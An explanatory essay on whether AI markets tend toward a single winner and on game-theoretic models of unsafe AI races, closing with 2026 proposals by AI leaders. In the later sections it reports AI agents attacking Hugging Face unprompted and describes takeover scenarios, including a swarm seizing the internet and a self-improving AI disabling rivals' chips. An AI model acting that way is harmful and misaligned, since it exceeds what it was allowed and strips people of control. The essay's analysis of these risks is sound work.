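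Learning from users is an advantage, but Korinek and Vipra say that user data isn't the main source of improvement in models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the company that is behind. If each extra conversation improves a model less than the one before, the company with fewer conversations gains more from its next million than the leader does. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market while varying the strength of the feedback from user data, and finds a point at which competition between several companies gives way to monopoly. The simulation doesn't measure how strong the feedback is in practice.

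### How hard is it to switch?

Chat histories and personal settings are hard to move between suppliers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that suppliers increasingly store customers' documents and their AI agents' memory, so switching can get harder even while prices fall. Mint expects developers to compete less over benchmark scores and more over who best knows a person's habits, work and relationships.

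The best data on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily move between models. Developers bill by the token, a short piece of text. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models that performed about 90% as well. Since customers using closed models could easily have switched, they were probably paying eight times as much for the higher quality.

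*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The study compared different models, and the cheap ones are often worse, so this doesn't show what would happen if a company cut the price of a good one. Customers do switch when the saving is large enough. For example, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

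Many customers don't need to choose a single supplier. Suppose an open-weight model can do 65% of a company's coding tasks at a tenth of what the best closed model costs. If the company can check code cheaply, it could try every task on the open-weight model first and send only the failures to the closed one. If 100 tasks would cost $100 on the closed model, the open-weight model could attempt all of them for $10, and the closed model the remaining 35 for $35. The bill would fall from $100 to $45, with at least as many successes.

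Several companies can also sell the same open-weight model, though their versions aren't identical. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models at competing providers. One provider's copy of a model did almost normally on knowledge questions but very badly on multi-step reasoning. Higher prices didn't reliably buy better quality.

### Falling prices and falling concentration

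*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of the cheapest class of models halved about every 13 months. Prices of the best models showed no clear trend, largely because reasoning models cost about 31 times as much as others.

Cheaper models soon come close to matching the best ones, and often come from the same company. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra, with nearly the same ability at a fifth of the price. Chinese models cost even less. Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, compares DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $0.87 per million output tokens with GPT-5.5's price of $30.

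*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also tracks market concentration, using an index that sums the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. The AI market's score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from two equal companies to five.

Such an index depends on what counts as the market, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, warns against inferring market power from concentration alone. A company with a small share of all AI sales could still be the only good supplier of one kind of AI, while one with a large share might lose that share within a month of raising prices.

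### Users and money in 2026

The company with the most users doesn't have the most revenue from models. OpenAI's figures below are those it gave investors, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Alphabet's are from its quarterly results, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Anthropic's customer count is from its share prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

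| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users or customers | 1.2 billion a week (ChatGPT) | 11,900 that spent at least $100,000 in a year | 1 billion a month (Gemini app) |
| Revenue, July to September | $10 billion | About $17 billion | $30.7 billion (all of Google Cloud) |
| Operating result, July to September | $10.9 billion loss | $567 million loss | $11.1 billion profit (all of Google Cloud) |

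OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the share that cloud companies keep when they sell Claude, which was about 8% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Anthropic would still be well ahead without it.

OpenAI had the first popular chatbot and once dominated the market, but Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, has overtaken it in revenue. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, whereas Anthropic sells mostly to businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. That growth suggests customers find Claude useful, but it is little evidence of whether they could switch to another supplier.

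OpenAI's lead in users has narrowed as well. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next AI app. By October, Gemini had a billion monthly users, though OpenAI counts weekly users instead. Google could promote Gemini to people who already used its search engine, email and phones, an advantage that start-ups lack.

### Has the single-supplier model already failed?

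Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this era has ended and that training a large model gives no lasting protection from rivals. Developers train mostly on public text, which anyone can collect. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 with a training run that reportedly cost under $6 million, and GPT-5 needed less initial training than GPT-4.5 while performing better.

Grogan also thinks a circular flow of money made the leading developers look more valuable than they were. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which spent heavily on Amazon's computers. Amazon booked the sales, and by February 2026 it valued its stake at $60.6 billion, based partly on its own estimates. High training costs helped both companies by bringing Amazon revenue and making Anthropic seem hard to copy. Grogan expects the profit to move to companies that build applications on top of cheap, interchangeable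 models.

Anthropic's prospectus, published seven months later, is hard to reconcile with this. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. That left 85 cents of every dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and sellers of a true commodity don't have such high margins. The company also still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised from investors, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so recycled investment can't explain most of its sales. One cheap training run also doesn't show that a newcomer could compete for $6 million, since developers spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

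But the high margin may be temporary. In the price war above, cutting prices worked because the company could serve all the customers it gained. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, and a company with no spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. Anthropic has since signed deals for roughly $800 billion of chips and computing, and other developers are expanding too. Price cuts will make more sense once that capacity arrives.

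Price cuts could do Anthropic a lot of damage. If it had sold the same amount in the first half of 2026 at half the price, it would have had about $5.8 billion left after serving customers, slightly less than it spent on computing for training, research and its own staff's use. Its five largest deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls those commitments the main risk if growth slows.

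So Grogan is right that spending heavily on training doesn't secure a monopoly, but models haven't become a commodity. The market seems more likely to end with a few large suppliers and cheap open-weight competitors than with a single supplier.

### Chips and cloud computing

The case for concentration is strongest in the market for the chips that AI companies use. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia sold 98% of the graphics chips in data centres in early 2024. Few companies can afford to buy such chips at the necessary scale. Alphabet expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, and its finance chief expects a significant increase in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Even Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more in the third quarter than its operations brought in.

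Anthropic, for example, depends heavily on the cloud companies Amazon and Google. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the two companies handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Both also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it through their own models. A cloud company in that position could favour its own model by raising a rival's costs or giving the rival less capacity.

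But Anthropic has spread its orders among several suppliers. About half of the $800 billion is for chips that Google designed and a little under a third is for Nvidia's, with Amazon and AMD supplying most of the rest. A supplier that demanded too much from Anthropic would lose business to the others. Control of chips and cloud services is therefore likely to produce a handful of powerful companies rather than a single one, unless they merge or reach an agreement.

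### Who keeps the profit?

If models did become interchangeable, the profit would go to whoever controlled something hard to replace. At present that is computing. Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled in a year, while OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue. The profit from computing could shrink once chips are plentiful. Graylin cites Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the early internet, as a warning. Cisco was right about the internet, but its shares fell by more than 86% after March 2000 and took until December 2025 to recover.

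Businesses that use AI could be the next to benefit. Graylin, Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson studied 51 successful projects and found that results depended on how the organisation worked, and never on which model it chose. Companies that let AI agents work independently and pass difficult cases to people reported a median productivity gain of 71%. They kept that gain, minus what they paid for the model.

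Businesses that save money by using AI might not keep the savings for long. If one accountancy firm halves its costs with AI, it earns more. If every firm does the same with similar models, they compete on price until the saving reaches their clients. If models are interchangeable, consumers are the most likely to benefit in the long run, and building the first general AI would bring much less profit than its investors expect.

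### Would general AI change the answer?

Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI could do any work, the market for models would be the entire economy. They also note that AI can speed up AI research, a feedback loop that online platforms never had, and that this could give the leader a monopoly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to close this loop, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Its rivals are trying to do the same, so a monopoly would follow only if one company got far ahead before the others succeeded.

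The owner of a general AI could also compete with its own customers. Suppose its AI can do a piece of legal work for $5 that people do for $100. If another developer sells equally good AI, anyone can offer the work for about $5, so the owner would gain little by opening a law firm. If nobody else has anything close, the owner can charge law firms nearly $100 or do the work itself and keep the difference. Most cases would fall in between. If an open-weight model can do the work for $35, including the cost of correcting its mistakes, the owner can't charge more than $35. Being first is therefore worth only as much as the owner's lead over the best AI available to everyone else, and only while that lead lasts.

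One company might still struggle to run everything. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), each firm has a size at which it produces the most per unit of size. AI that is better at coordinating changes that size, but AI that is better at individual tasks doesn't, because it benefits large and small firms equally. If thousands of copies of a general AI could work together without the meetings, misunderstandings and office politics that slow down large companies, the most productive size might become enormous. The result is theoretical, but it suggests tracking how well AI agents cooperate as well as how capable each one is.

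General AI could also make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Much of the cost of switching comes from skilled work, such as moving records, rewriting instructions and testing the results, which a capable agent could do overnight. Suppliers would then have to keep customers through contracts or by refusing to hand over stored data.

The owner might prefer not to sell its best system if it could earn more by using the system to design drugs or trade shares than by charging customers for access. Anthropic already devotes at least two thirds of its computing to training, research and internal use. However, a developer that must pay $103 billion a year for computing needs income soon, and customers it turned away could go to its rivals. If a company did keep its best system to itself, market share would become a poor guide to power, because the company's share of sales would fall as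 its advantage grew.

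## Does expecting a single winner make AI more dangerous?

The belief that the first to build general AI will dominate everyone else can do harm even if it is false and winning would bring little. If two governments both believe it, each has a reason to hurry, cut back on safety work and sabotage the other. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

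Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In a 2022 draft of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager recall that the physicist Edward Teller feared a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He urged the US government to wait for more calculations. His team showed that the danger was improbable, but he and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The government put speed first partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to a bomb. The project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear Germany would lose the war.

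Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage also gave more aggressive advice in a crisis exercise that RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants first learned of a Chinese plan to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, then heard that an American company claimed to have AGI and wanted government support. The more aggressive response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Participants were not randomly assigned these beliefs, so those who already favoured tough policies may have been quicker to believe in the advantage.

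*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested behaviour more directly. In each round, two players each chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random. Whoever was ahead won a prize, but a player who won after making unsafe moves risked a setback. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe move. If countries behave the same way, a country that is behind and thinks it is about to lose everything may be more dangerous than the leader.

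### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score builds its AI first:

Score = capability − safety

The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9, while team B has a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.5. B wins despite being less capable, because its capability minus its safety level is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for A. The world then faces a 50% chance of disaster.

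Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The paper calls e "enmity", but it needn't involve hatred. A team that expects the winner to take everything has an e of 1, because losing to a safe rival would be as bad for it as a disaster. A team that expects to share in the benefits has a lower e.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, in which every team has chosen the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

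| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

In this example, believing that the loser gets nothing raises the risk in every case except the one where the risk was zero. Having more teams also raises it, because a team suffers for its own carelessness only if it wins. With five equal teams, each wins a fifth of the time and so has less to lose by cutting safety. More teams don't raise the risk when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

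Surprisingly, it is dangerous for all the teams to know each other's capability. The most capable team then always wins, but it lowers its safety level until the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. With an e of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader settles on a safety level of 0.3, because the runner-up could then win only by taking no precautions. The closest races are therefore the most dangerous, and the leading American companies are very close in capability.

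This result relies on the extreme assumption that the smallest advantage guarantees victory. When luck also plays a part, as in the published version of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's paper, teams that learn they are level compete harder, while teams that learn they are far apart relax. In the draft, the relaxing effect is often stronger when luck matters a lot, which makes open information safer than secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. So the case for keeping rivals ignorant is weak. The effect of enmity is more robust, since Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that more enmity makes a race riskier whatever the teams know.

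### When restraint can last

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone is racing. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to race. In their model, each country can develop AGI carefully or accelerate. The first to build it receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A careful country has a chance x, below 50%, of beating one that accelerates.

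Suppose A is 100, c is 10 and x is 25%. The table shows what a country can expect if second place is worth 20, and if it is worth 80:

| The country's choice | B = 20, rival careful | B = 20, rival accelerates | B = 80, rival careful | B = 80, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 30 | 90 | 75 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 | 85 | 80 |

When second place is worth 20, accelerating pays better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When second place is worth 80, a country whose rival is careful does better by being careful too. In general, the dilemma exists if

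(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The danger is the same in both halves of the table. The halves differ only in how much the countries think they would lose by coming second, and that difference is enough to determine whether an agreement holds or collapses.

Even when second place is worth 80, a country does better by accelerating if it expects its rival to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, so that each side can prove it is keeping its promise. Their model assumes that two reckless countries are no more dangerous than one. If the second lowered payoffs by a further 25, a country in the left half of the table would get 25 by matching a reckless rival and 30 by staying careful.

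Countries make these decisions repeatedly, so each may avoid cheating for fear of ruining years of useful cooperation. But that fear deters cheating only while AGI seems far away, because once AGI might arrive in the next round, countries have little future cooperation left to lose.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives another way to estimate how large the prize must be before an agreement to stop racing fails. A country that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The paper sets the safety of a racing country at 0.85. If that means a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, a country that races alone can expect at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees victory. Two evenly matched countries that both stop can each expect 1 − W ÷ 2. A country can therefore gain by breaking the agreement only if W is above 0.3.

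Other models predict worse outcomes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage, and the prospect of new "wonder weapons" makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes growing dangers that threaten both countries.

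### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter anyone

It seems obvious that a sufficiently terrible risk would make everybody stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, argues that it might not. In Tan's model, the developer that deploys AGI first can expect

(1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

V is the value of a safe AGI, p is the chance that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the market, D is the cost of a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. The follower can expect

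S × p × V − (1 − p) × D

Suppose V is 100, D is 200, I is 0 and p is 0.7. If nobody deploys, assume that both sides get nothing:

| | Winner takes all (S = 0) | Follower gets 40% (S = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 10 | −18 |
| Rival deploys first | −60 | −32 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

In a winner-takes-all race, a developer that expects its rival to wait would deploy, for a gain of 10. It would hold back if the follower got 40%, because it would lose 18 by deploying. But a developer that expects its rival to deploy should go first in both cases, because losing 18 is still better than losing 32. Tan calls such situations the "suicide region", in which developers deploy AI that they expect to leave them worse off.

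Making the catastrophe ten times as bad doesn't remove the incentive to go first. With D at 2,000 and S at 0, going first is worth −530 and coming second −600. Going first is still better by 70, because both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. A smaller prize can remove the incentive. If deployment costs 20 and the follower gets 40%, going first is worth −38 and coming second −32, so neither side wants to be first. Tan therefore suggests agreements to share the profits of AGI, and large deposits that developers would forfeit if they deployed a system without safety certification.

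Abraham's team and Tan disagree about whether fear can stop a race mainly because they make different assumptions about the rival. Abraham's team assumes both countries can avoid the danger by being careful, while Tan assumes the race is under way and the rival will deploy regardless.

The decision also depends on how much waiting would raise p. Suppose a delay would raise it from 0.7 to 0.9. In a winner-takes-all race, going first would then be worth 70 and coming second −20. A developer with an even chance of either could expect 25 by waiting, more than the 10 it would get by deploying now, but only if its rival also waits.

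Well-meaning developers can make the problem worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. If D is 200, the developer gains an extra 40 by preventing the rival from going first. This gain rises with D, so the people who fear a catastrophe most may race the hardest. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one of them is right. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have all justified building powerful AI partly by arguing that others would do it worse.

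### Is it ever right to race?

The main argument for racing is that somebody worse might win. An authoritarian government with a decisive strategic advantage could abolish free elections everywhere and make its rule permanent, and a democracy that slowed down alone would make this more likely. Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases, so every year of delay means more deaths. They also argue that safety researchers learn most from the newest models, so slowing AI down would slow their work too.

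Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this and still oppose racing. They point out that even perfect alignment, meaning AI that does what its developers intend, would prevent only one of several possible catastrophes. The winner might misuse an obedient AI. A rival might start a war to prevent it from winning. Societies might break down under too much rapid change, or gradually hand all their important decisions to machines. Dealing with these dangers requires laws, treaties and institutions, which AI can't speed up very much.

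Racing also weakens safety research. If it doubles the pace of AI, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their view in a table of payoffs, which they intend only as a ranking. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is just as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so the table supports restraint less well than the two philosophers suggest.

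Their main argument is that a country's choice to race or hold back affects what its rival does. Suppose a rival is 90% likely to race against a country that is racing. On their numbers, racing then has an expected value of 1.2 for that country. Holding back has an expected value of 1.5 if it cuts the rival's chance of racing to 50%. If it cuts that chance only to 70%, the value falls to 0.9 and the country should race. The case against racing therefore depends on how strongly rivals respond to restraint, which nobody has measured. They also cite research from 2025 that found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI. If that research was right, American talk of a race could help start one.

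They leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. If a race between the two is likely to end in human extinction, losing to the rival might be the better outcome.

### One winner or many?

Someone might accept that races are dangerous and still want a single winner, because a winner could end the race. With no rivals to fear, it could spend years testing each new system. It could also stop anyone else from building dangerous AI without negotiating a treaty.

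With a single winner, everyone's safety would depend on one project. If its AI turned out to have harmful goals, nobody else would have a comparable system to contain it. The project would also have to make each new generation of its AI safe. If each of 20 generations had a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 82%. And if the project's leaders abused their power, no one could stop them.

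When there are many developers, others can notice and correct one developer's mistake. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. Customers and governments can also switch suppliers, which gives each developer a reason to act responsibly.

However, competition can push organisations to hand decisions to AI. A bank that has a person check every decision may lose business to one that leaves them all to AI, and a general may face similar pressure to leave decisions about weapons to AI. Each step can be sensible for the organisation that takes it, while people as a whole gradually lose control.

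More developers also mean more chances of misuse. If ten developers each have a 2% chance per year of letting criminals misuse a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 18%. A single developer with a 5% chance would be safer by that measure. The better arrangement depends largely on whether the world could recover from the first serious failure. If it could, ten developers who can help repair the damage may be better than one who can't be replaced. But if a single failure could kill most people, having fewer chances of failure matters more.

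Having many systems also gives less protection if they share the same faults. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If developers train their models in similar ways, one company's AI may not reliably guard against another's.

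Even if a single winner would be best, a race is a bad way to choose one because the developer that takes the fewest precautions has an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams instead. A merger can produce a single project without a race, and the merged teams can monitor one another.

### What AI leaders said in 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on AI companies to slow down, for two reasons. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable swarm could do enormous damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

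Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI, with help from their governments.
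3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to check that each side complies.

The evaluators would provide some of the verification that Abraham and colleagues consider essential. Agreed limits would also let a company slow down without falling behind. But countries would still compete under the plan, since Amodei wants to preserve the American lead and keep the controls on chip exports.

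Altman backed the proposal and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Musk also endorsed it, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

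Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The proposal could still be right, but the leader has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps everyone in their present positions, which is a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

Amodei's November essay moved in that direction by proposing laws, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without humans involved. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers, but he admits that leading this race also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore also drawing others into a race to superintelligence.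 He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks this works less well.

Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff in October, according to reports based on an article in The Information. In the first, an international agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy would inspect the most powerful systems before release. In the second, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the leading laboratories would merge into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer builds AI that improves itself and becomes powerful enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026)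 interprets this as cutting rivals off from chips.

Altman reportedly favours the international agency and called the single-company outcome "terrible". Infobae reports that OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to support. But The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he also told staff OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.
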